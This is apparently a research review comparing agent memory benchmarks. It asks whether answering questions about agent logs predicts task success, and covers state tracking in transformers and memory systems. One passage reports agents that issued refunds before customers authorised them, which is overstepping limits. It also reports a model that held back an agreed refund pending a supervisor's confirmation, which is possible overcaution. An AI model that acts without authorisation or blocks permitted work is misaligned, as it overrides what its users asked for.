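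Differences between episodes could also have affected the memory systems' scores. In the main test, Mem0 averaged 44.4% on runs that ended early and 29.2% on runs that lasted the full 200 steps. The drop was smaller for LangMem (56.9% to 46.9%) and A-MEM (52.6% to 47.5%). A system whose own episodes were shorter than GPT-4.1's would therefore tend to score higher on its own episodes, whether or not having played them helped. A fairer test would be to record an episode played by one system, give the log to a second copy of that system that hadn't played, and ask both copies the same questions.

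Li and colleagues also tested eleven people, who played text games for about 40 minutes per episode and then answered the questions about their own episodes twice, once from memory and once with the log open. They got 23.2% right from memory and 65.6% with the log. In a small follow-up, allowing three minutes per question instead of one raised the open-log score to 71.6%. Three of the participants also played Crafter, where they scored 15.8% from memory and 59.2% with the record open.

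Most of the correct answers with the log open therefore came from looking things up. The players may still have tracked the game as they played, since someone can know exactly what they are carrying at step 120 and forget it by the end of the episode. The score from memory measures what people retained, and many questions ask for details that nobody would try to remember, such as exact item counts at a numbered step.

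Asking about the current state during the episode would test tracking better. An experimenter could pause the game at step 6, hide the log, and ask where the key is. A memory system could take the same test if it had to answer from what it had stored by then. Its storage would also need a limit, since otherwise it could keep the whole log.

### What happens inside the model

A language model with the log in its prompt has no separate store to inspect, but there is theory about what it can compute. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel. Before writing anything, the model therefore goes through the same number of successive stages of computation for a log of ten steps as for one of ten thousand.

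Researchers believe that transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot do some kinds of state tracking. The usual example is giving the final order of five objects in a row after a series of rearrangements. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal emphasised in 2024 that this task is as hard as any problem in a large family that includes many natural state-tracking tasks. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it for sequences of every length. With three objects, a fixed number of layers is enough in principle.

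A model can avoid this limit by writing down the new order after each rearrangement. It then only has to apply one change at a time to the order it has just written, and the number of stages grows with the length of the sequence. A program with a loop works the same way. The limit may therefore affect tests that require an immediate answer, but not tests that allow written reasoning or code.

The limit also matters less for ordinary logs than it may seem, because the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rearrangements. If each layer combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements and twenty for a million. Many changes in agent logs are even easier to track, because each new value replaces the old one.

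Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that trained models do something close to combining neighbours. They trained small language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every step, without any written reasoning. To see how the models did this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current order from the model's internal activations at each layer. They also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, copied some of the activations from the original run into the new run, and checked whether the original answer came back.

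The models learned one of two methods. In the first, early layers combine neighbouring rearrangements, and later layers combine the results into longer and longer stretches. For each stretch, the model stores how that stretch would change any starting order, not the order at that point. In the key episode, the equivalent for steps 6 and 7 would be "if the agent starts in the study with the key, it ends in the kitchen and the key is in the box". In the second method, the model first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combines rearrangements in a similar way to choose among the rest.

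Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any model simulated the sequence one step at a time. A model that reliably gets the state right may therefore not be maintaining it in the everyday sense of keeping a current version and revising it.

The models' accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then dropped steeply. Models that used the odd-or-even shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences. They still got the odd-or-even part right at lengths where they no longer got the full order right, so a test of that part alone would have missed the failure. The experiment used small models trained on this one task, and the researchers leave open whether larger models use the same methods on situations described in ordinary language.

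### Inspecting what a memory system has stored

Unlike a plain model, a memory system stores facts that researchers can read directly. In *Beyond Downstream QA*, Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) compared these facts with the system's answers to questions. Their benchmark, FEB-30, has 30 short histories in which a fact changes over a series of emails, meeting notes and other documents. In one, a customer runs a database on its own premises, considers two cloud services, chooses one and starts to move its data. No agent acts in these histories, so they test whether a system can update facts from documents rather than from an agent's log.

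After each document, a model judge checked which of the expected claims the system had stored. At the end, the system answered questions about the final state, and a judge marked each answer as right, partly right or wrong. Averaged over eleven runs, the system stored 60.6% of the expected claims but scored 48.8% on the questions. The two scores for a single history differed by an average of 16.8 points, in either direction. In about a fifth of cases, one score was above 50% and the other below it.

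For this system, this gap came mostly from question scores that understated its memory, rather than from correct answers that hid a faulty one. Toma and colleagues designed one of their six categories to produce such correct answers, but in that category the system stored 82.2% of the claims and scored only 54.5% on the questions. Across the whole benchmark, the answers scored more than five points above the stored facts in just three of the 30 histories, and in each of those three, the answer was only partly right in every run.

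Part of the gap also comes from the scoring. The score for stored facts is an average over the whole history, while the questions are about its end. The system had stored about 65% of the expected claims after the first document but only about 50% after the fifth, so the average is higher than the score at the end would be. The answers are also marked coarsely. In 16 of the 30 histories, the system received half marks in all eleven runs. A system that knew 60% of the relevant facts and one that knew 40% could both get "partly right" every time.

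Even so, inspection is the most direct way to find out whether a memory system maintains a state. For an environment with a backend, a program could save the true state after every step and compare it with what the system had stored by then. This would catch a system that recorded the wrong location for the key at step 7 and corrected it at step 9, an error that a question at the end would miss. But it would be unfair to a system that keeps the original log and works out the state when needed, because it may store no statement about the key.

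### When reconstruction is enough

If an agent keeps its log and can search it while working, reconstructing the state on demand is a useful skill in its own right. An agent that maintains a state and records the wrong location for the key may carry the error through every later step, while one that rereads the log has another chance to get the location right. It also doesn't have to guess in advance which details will matter.

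AgentLongBench offers some support for keeping the log. Fang and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B with either the history itself or one of several memory and search systems. The model did better with the history at most lengths, although it did slightly better with one memory system, MemoryOS, at 32K tokens. In the guessing game, any condition can affect the final answer, so a summary that drops one may leave the wrong candidates.

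Reconstructing the state takes time, however, whereas a maintained state is available immediately. In the test with 100 logs, Wu and colleagues' AgentRunbook-C needed an average of 108 seconds to gather the evidence for a question. Each log has about 28 page states, so an agent that checked the state at every one would spend about 50 minutes on checking alone. Searching only its own current log would be much faster, but the total time would still grow with every check.

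The agent also has to check the log without being prompted. In the episode with the key, the log at step 8 contains everything needed to work out that the key is in the kitchen. A benchmark question such as "Where is the key?" specifies what to look for, but an agent in the middle of a task has to generate that question itself.

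## Whether good answers predict good actions

Most people who test a memory system want an agent that completes more tasks, so the obvious test is to connect the system to an agent and count the tasks it completes. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for asking questions instead.

One reason is that answering questions takes much less time than playing games. On TextWorld, a model with the log in its prompt took 1.4 seconds on average to answer a question, while an agent took 2,176 seconds, or about 36 minutes, to play one game. With the search system HippoRAG, the figures were 12.1 and 3,660 seconds. At the faster rates, answering AMA-Bench's 2,496 human-written questions in sequence would take about an hour, while running one task for each of its 208 logs would take more than five days. Questions can also be answered in parallel, but the 80 to 100 steps of a game have to be taken in order.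 The comparison leaves out the time needed to produce the logs, though benchmark makers only have to produce them once.

The other reason is that errors are easier to attribute. A wrong answer has fewer possible causes than a failed task, which may result from the agent's memory, planning or use of tools. Zhao and colleagues argue that a wrong answer is directly traceable to memory quality, but that is too strong, since their model got 54% of the BabyAI questions wrong even with the raw evidence steps in its prompt. An experimenter can also repeat the same question with only the evidence steps, whereas there is no equally simple way to repeat a failed game.

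These advantages matter only if the answers say something about how the agent will perform.

### Six memory systems and one agent

To check this, Zhao and colleagues attached six memory systems, one at a time, to the same Qwen3-32B agent. The agent played TextWorld games and worked on Spider2, a set of tasks that require writing database queries. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the accuracy on questions about the same environment.

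| Memory system | TextWorld questions | TextWorld tasks | Spider2 questions | Spider2 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent | 40.4 | 51.5 | 57.4 | 26.2 |
| Log in prompt | 33.0 | 47.5 | 50.9 | 23.5 |
| Similarity search | 13.9 | 37.5 | 45.4 | 21.4 |
| MemoryBank | 11.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 17.2 |
| Mem0 | 11.8 | 30.0 | 12.9 | 15.6 |
| HippoRAG | 11.6 | 27.5 | 50.5 | 23.8 |

The correlation between question scores and task scores is 0.96 on TextWorld and 0.98 on Spider2, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. All six systems rank in the same order on both measures on TextWorld. On Spider2, only HippoRAG and the log in the prompt swap places.

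Six systems are few, however. Fisher's transformation gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.577 for n = 6. For r = 0.96, z is 1.946, and its 95% interval runs from 0.814 to 3.077. Converting the ends back gives correlations of 0.67 and 0.996. For r = 0.98, the interval is 0.82 to 0.998. The method assumes a random sample of systems, but Zhao and colleagues chose these six and built one of them, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

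Even a correlation of 0.67 would be useful for choosing a memory system, though the question scores predict how systems rank on tasks better than how far apart they are. On TextWorld, similarity search and HippoRAG differ by only 2.3 points on questions but by ten points on tasks. The task difference is probably not just luck, because similarity search did better at every level of difficulty (68% against 63% on easy games, 48% against 30% on medium ones, 26% against 12% on hard ones, and 8% against 5% on very hard ones). AMA-Agent beats keeping the log in the prompt by 7.4 points on questions but by only four on tasks.

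Task success also rises much less with question accuracy on Spider2. Between Mem0 and AMA-Agent, question accuracy rises by 44.5 points and task success by only 10.6. A straight line fitted to the six points gives about 12% task success at zero question accuracy, so some tasks evidently don't depend on what the questions measure.

### Why one model isn't enough

Every agent in this study used the same model to make decisions, so the ability to plan, write queries and recover from errors stayed the same. Only the information that reached the model changed. If a memory system loses the location of the key, the model can neither say where the key is nor fetch it. One would expect a high correlation under those conditions.

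Models also differ in all the other abilities. One model may answer questions about the key perfectly but plan badly, while another may answer less well but check its inventory before every important action. The correlation could therefore be much weaker across models, and this experiment doesn't show by how much. The experiment supports using question scores to compare memory systems for a given model, but using them to choose a model would need separate evidence.

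The order of the memory systems can depend on the model. On AMA-Bench's human-written questions, MemoryBank came third of six systems with Qwen3-32B and fifth with Qwen3-8B. With GPT-5-mini, HippoRAG2 fell from second to fifth, although that run also used the computed questions instead of the human-written ones. Only AMA-Agent's first place stayed the same, though Zhao and colleagues describe the order as preserved.

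### What a question supplies

Anyone who reads the log of the episode with the key can tell where the key is after step 8, but at step 9 the agent acted as if it was holding the key.

The reader learns from the question that the key's location matters and when to look it up, but the agent has to work out both for itself. It could have checked the location at step 8, before trying the drawer, or at step 6, before leaving the study.

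The agent then has to act on the answer. After step 8, it has to turn "in the kitchen box" into a plan of four actions: go west, take the key, go east, and put the key in the drawer. A model could give the right answer and still fail to make that plan.

Acting also includes gathering information, as when the agent opened the box at step 1. When a model answers questions about a finished log, another agent has already done the exploring.

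Mistakes in answering and acting also have different consequences. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Organization*, point out that answers to recall questions don't alter the environment or invalidate later states. But when the agent carried the key back to the kitchen, it had to make every later decision from a worse position.

Some of these differences make acting easier. After step 9, the agent learns from the game's output that it isn't carrying the key, and a competent agent could recover without having tracked anything. This may be how the agent with Mem0 completed 30% of its TextWorld tasks even though its memory supported right answers to fewer than 12% of the questions.

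### Scoring what the agent does

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the need for memory into its tasks. The benchmark divides each of its 701 tasks into subtasks that an agent completes in separate sessions, and the agent can't see the log of an earlier session unless its memory supplies it. In a shopping task, for example, the agent buys six products one at a time, and each has to be compatible with its earlier purchases. The average task has 6.9 subtasks and takes 57 steps.

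The main experiments used GPT-5-mini, either with the earlier sessions in its prompt or with one of nine memory and search systems. A task counts as a success if the final bundle or travel plan satisfies every requirement, or if the agent answers the last search query or problem correctly.

| Environment | Tasks | Earlier sessions in prompt | Best memory or search system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 1% | 0% |
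| Group travel planning | 270 | 0% | 0% |
| Web search with added conditions | 221 | 6% | 28% |
| Research mathematics | 40 | 21% | 25% |
| Physics | 20 | 50% | 60% |

Small errors accumulate in these tasks. In shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79% of individual purchases but only 12% of full bundles. Stronger models are now available, so these success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

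He and colleagues contrast these results with near-saturated scores on LoCoMo, the conversation benchmark, and conclude that success on recall tests doesn't carry over to acting. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Zhao and colleagues measured LoCoMo scores of only 63.5% for Mem0 and 65.4% for GraphRAG, two of the systems in MemoryArena. MemoryArena's tasks are also hard for reasons besides memory. A travel plan has 30 slots, the mathematics comes from research papers, and He and colleagues removed every web-search question that an agent could answer in a single interaction.

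A better test is whether the systems that answer questions well also do well in MemoryArena. Seven setups appear in both benchmarks. The AMA-Bench scores are for Qwen3-32B on the human-written questions, and the MemoryArena scores are averages over the five environments with GPT-5-mini.

| Setup | AMA-Bench questions | MemoryArena tasks |
|---|---|---|
| History in prompt | 51.8% | 16% |
| MemoRAG | 46.1% | 17% |
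| Similarity search | 42.3% | 20% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 34.4% | 17% |
| MemGPT, now called Letta | 33.0% | 14% |
| GraphRAG | 32.6% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 13% |

The correlation is about 0.5, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so the data fit anything from a strong relationship to none. This is a harder test than Zhao and colleagues' own comparison, because the models, the tasks and some details of the memory systems differ. The success rates are also close together, partly because every memory system scored zero in two of the five environments. Still, the setup with the best AMA-Bench score did worse in MemoryArena than plain similarity search.

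If a model is too weak for a task, the choice of memory system hardly matters. *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel-planning test with a Qwen3-8B agent, giving partial credit for each requirement that a plan met. The agent scored between 2.6% and 4.0% with every memory system. On the same measure, GPT-5-mini scored 52% with the history in its prompt and between 0% and 51% with memory and search systems. The smaller model's scores varied so little across memory systems that differences in question accuracy could have predicted almost nothing about its success.

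The shopping tasks also show that an agent may need different information to act than a similarity search returns. Chen, Lai and colleagues describe a case in which the agent's next purchase had to match a product it had already bought, whose description included gold. One memory system, MemoryOS, returned records of the agent's browsing for that product but not of the item it finally bought, and the agent then chose an incompatible unicorn-themed product. Their own system, MAGE, keeps a tree of the agent's actions. It summarises each finished subgoal and checks the summary. When it detects a mistake, it returns to an earlier point and starts a new branch, so the failed attempt drops out of the current history. MAGE raised average success on MemoryArena by 7.8 to 20.4 points over the systems they compared it with, while using 55.1% fewer tokens than keeping the full history. On a question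 about what the agent had looked at, a memory system would score better if it kept the failed attempts that MAGE sets aside.

### Having a fact and using it

An agent may fail a task because it lacked a fact or because it had the fact and didn't use it, and a low success rate alone doesn't show which. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MERIT, that can often be used to distinguish the two. Its tasks come in series of short episodes about customer support, IT operations or personal assistance. In one episode, for example, a customer agrees to a partial refund but tells the agent not to process it yet. A later episode may change the amount. In the last episode, the agent has to issue the refund, and it can find the amount only in its memory.

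A program checks that the needed value is missing from the final episode's inputs and from the starting database, then scores the agent by the state of the database at the end. In an early version, some agents processed refunds as soon as customers mentioned them, so the final episode counted as a success before the agent had done anything in it. Mishra and Mishra now require the correct state to come about during the final episode. Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in none of the tasks that depended on an earlier episode and in 83% to 100% of those that didn't.

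On tasks where a fact had changed, similarity search retrieved the latest value for GPT-4.1-mini in 55 episodes. The agent acted on it in 30 of them (55%). A human annotator's check suggests that the program misses some cases in which the agent used the value, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

The search often returned the old value as well as the current one, with nothing to show which was newer. If Mishra and Mishra had asked the agent for the current amount, it might have given the old one, so the result doesn't establish that the agent could have answered correctly in all 25 cases where it acted wrongly. Such stale-state errors would also lower a question score. The experiment does show that checking whether a memory contains the right value can greatly overstate how useful the memory is.

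MERIT's agents did better with memories that replace old values. For three models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5), average success on the changed facts was 48% to 72% with similarity search and 93% to 100% with a summary that a language model rewrote after each episode. This is almost the reverse of the AMA-Bench result, where running summaries did badly. MERIT's agents need only a few current values, which a summary keeps, whereas AMA-Bench's questions are often about individual steps, which a summary drops. A question-answering test can therefore rank memory systems wrongly for a task that needs different facts from those the test covers.

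With every earlier episode in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75% of the customer-support tasks with changed facts, compared with 100% for the three models above. It quoted the agreed refund but asked for a supervisor's confirmation instead of issuing it, because the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". That may be sensible in a real company, where a customer could invent an agreement. This is only one test of 50 episodes, but it clearly shows a difference between models that no question about the refund would detect.

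### Reminding an agent of what it has seen

If agents often fail to use facts they already have, a well-timed reminder should help. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 in *Remember When It Matters*. They call it "behavioral state decay" when a fact is still in the log, and perhaps even in the prompt, but no longer affects what the agent does.

Their system runs a second model alongside the agent. At every step, the second model reads the last eight messages and updates a store of facts about the task, earlier attempts and their results. It then either adds a short reminder to the agent's next prompt or leaves the prompt unchanged. In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the booking system listed them as a regular member. Without reminders, the agent paid compensation based on the claim. When the second model was running, it added a reminder to rely on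 the verified record.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders. The tests were Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench, in which the agent serves simulated customers.

| Test | Agent | Tasks | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
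| τ²-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 278 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 278 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The largest gain is seven more tasks out of 85, and the gain for Opus on the same test is two. Sonnet's reminders also came from a stronger model, so better judgement may have contributed to its gain as well as better memory. A variant without the store of facts suggests this too, because Sonnet's score on τ²-Bench still rose to 60.8% when the second model could only comment on recent events.

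Another variant tested more directly whether having a fact is enough. It showed the agent the whole store at every step instead of selected reminders, and Sonnet scored 58.6%, compared with 61.2% for the full system in the same set of runs. The lower score is consistent with the idea that agents need help noticing which fact matters. But the gap is only about seven conversations out of 278, and a version that had to remind the agent at every step scored 61.5%.

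### Asking the agent in the middle of a task

The log of the key episode can't show whether the agent had lost track of the key at step 9 or had the right information and failed to use it. Asking "Are you carrying the key?" just before step 9 would help distinguish these explanations.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal. The agent ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. While it reasoned about its next move, the researchers repeatedly interrupted copies of its reasoning. They made one copy choose a direction immediately and asked others about the state, such as whether the agent held the key or whether there was a wall to its left. The questions couldn't influence the real move because they were put only to copies.

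Okcu and colleagues present three cases in which the model correctly reported that the way was blocked and then walked into the wall. The cases are illustrations, so they don't show how common this failure is.

A larger analysis covered 682 points at which the model's preferred direction changed during its reasoning. The researchers compared the model's answers before and after each change to six questions about the current state. At least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 cases (2.1%). The model also switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of these.

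So changes in the model's preference seldom came from corrections to the state it reported. Finding the shortest route takes further computation even when the positions of the walls are known, so a model's preference can change without any new information about the grid. Adding the answers to a baseline somewhat improved forecasts of whether a good preference would soon turn bad, from 0.273 to 0.334 on a measure of precision where 1 is perfect.

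This agent saw the whole grid and its own inventory at every step, so it had no history to track. The study tests the link between a reported state and an action, but it can't show how strong that link is when the agent has to work out the state from a long log.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) does hide the state, and it compares several models. Each model manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six changing conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, show up only in noisy weekly figures. With every order, the agent has to write down what it thinks is happening, and Deb and Krishnan grade these statements separately from the costs.

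They measure the quality of the decisions by

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference).

The simple rule restocks to a fixed level and ignores all warning signs. The reference is a program that calculates the probability of each hidden condition from the same weekly figures the agent sees, then simulates possible futures to choose an order. An agent that does as well as the reference scores 1, and one that incurs higher costs than the simple rule scores below 0.

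Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each played the same 50 scenarios. All four identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their skill scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. The two models that did worse than the rule that ignores the warning signs were slightly faster at naming the problems.

Because the models' detection rates are so close together, the results can't show how much a model would gain from detecting more. They do show that models can describe the state about equally well and act on it very differently. In some scenarios, the port is congested while demand is rising. Stopping orders until the port clears is expensive in these scenarios, though it seems prudent, because orders placed during the congestion arrive just as it ends. A correct diagnosis of the state doesn't include this information. Of all the models, the two weakest ran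 out of stock least often in weeks they had diagnosed correctly, but from their records they seem to have spent more on preventing shortages than it was worth.

The reference program uses the exact probabilities that govern the hidden conditions, while the models get only a description in words. Part of the models' shortfall may therefore come from missing information about how long a problem is likely to last. This can't explain the differences among the four models, which all got the same description.

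Researchers can also measure the value of unused information without asking the model questions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reads a model's beliefs from its internal activations and calculates the payoff of the best response to them. The difference between that payoff and the model's actual payoff measures how much it loses by not acting on its beliefs in the best way.

### Training on questions about logs

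If answering questions about logs and acting well draw on the same abilities, training a model to answer such questions should also improve how it acts. *TrajLong*, which builds questions about file contents by replaying edits, tests this by training versions of Qwen3-14B on different kinds of questions from agent logs. Each version was trained on 30 billion tokens of general text and 10 billion tokens of log-based material, then received the same final training in how to act as an agent. The baseline received only the final training.

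The version trained on state-tracking questions beat the baseline on all 12 agent benchmarks, which cover search, tool use and coding. But so did a version trained to retrieve a specific passage and one trained to combine several documents. The table gives the average over the 12 benchmarks and the results on four of them. The last row shows a version trained on the raw logs without any questions.

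| Extra training | Average of 12 | FSC-V2 (financial search) | SkillsBench (tool use) | SWE-Verified (coding) | SWE-Pro (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 35.1 | 6.5 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| Retrieval questions | 27.6 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 50.9 | 32.2 |
| Multi-document questions | 27.2 | 42.7 | 6.9 | 52.1 | 35.1 |
| State-tracking questions | 28.5 | 41.0 | 12.0 | 53.1 | 35.9 |
| Raw logs, no questions | – | 40.9 | 9.3 | 53.6 | 35.9 |

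State-tracking questions raised the average by 5.9 points, retrieval questions by 5.0 and multi-document questions by 4.6. Most of the improvement therefore isn't specific to state tracking. On the two coding benchmarks, where one would most expect practice with file contents to help, the raw logs alone did just as well.

The training method probably explains much of this. The models learned to predict every token of the material, including the logs, so all the versions got practice with how agents work and what tools return. They also trained on 30 billion tokens of other text that the baseline didn't. To isolate the effect of state tracking, one would compare versions trained on the same logs that differ only in their questions, then check whether the gains were largest on tasks that hide part of the state.

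Training on state-tracking questions may have a specific benefit on SkillsBench, where the state-tracking version scored 12.0, compared with 9.3 for both the retrieval version and the raw logs. Among the three question-trained versions, it scored highest on six of the 12 benchmarks, and the other two scored highest on three each. With one training run of each kind, differences of this size could come from chance.

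*TrajLong* also compares question scores with agent scores directly. Four differently trained versions of the model ranked in the same order by how much they improved at finding items in a long text and by how much they improved on a Chinese web-search benchmark. This is weak evidence about state tracking, because two rankings of four items match by chance one time in 24 and the questions tested retrieval. Still, it compares trained models with one another, which the study of six memory systems could not do.
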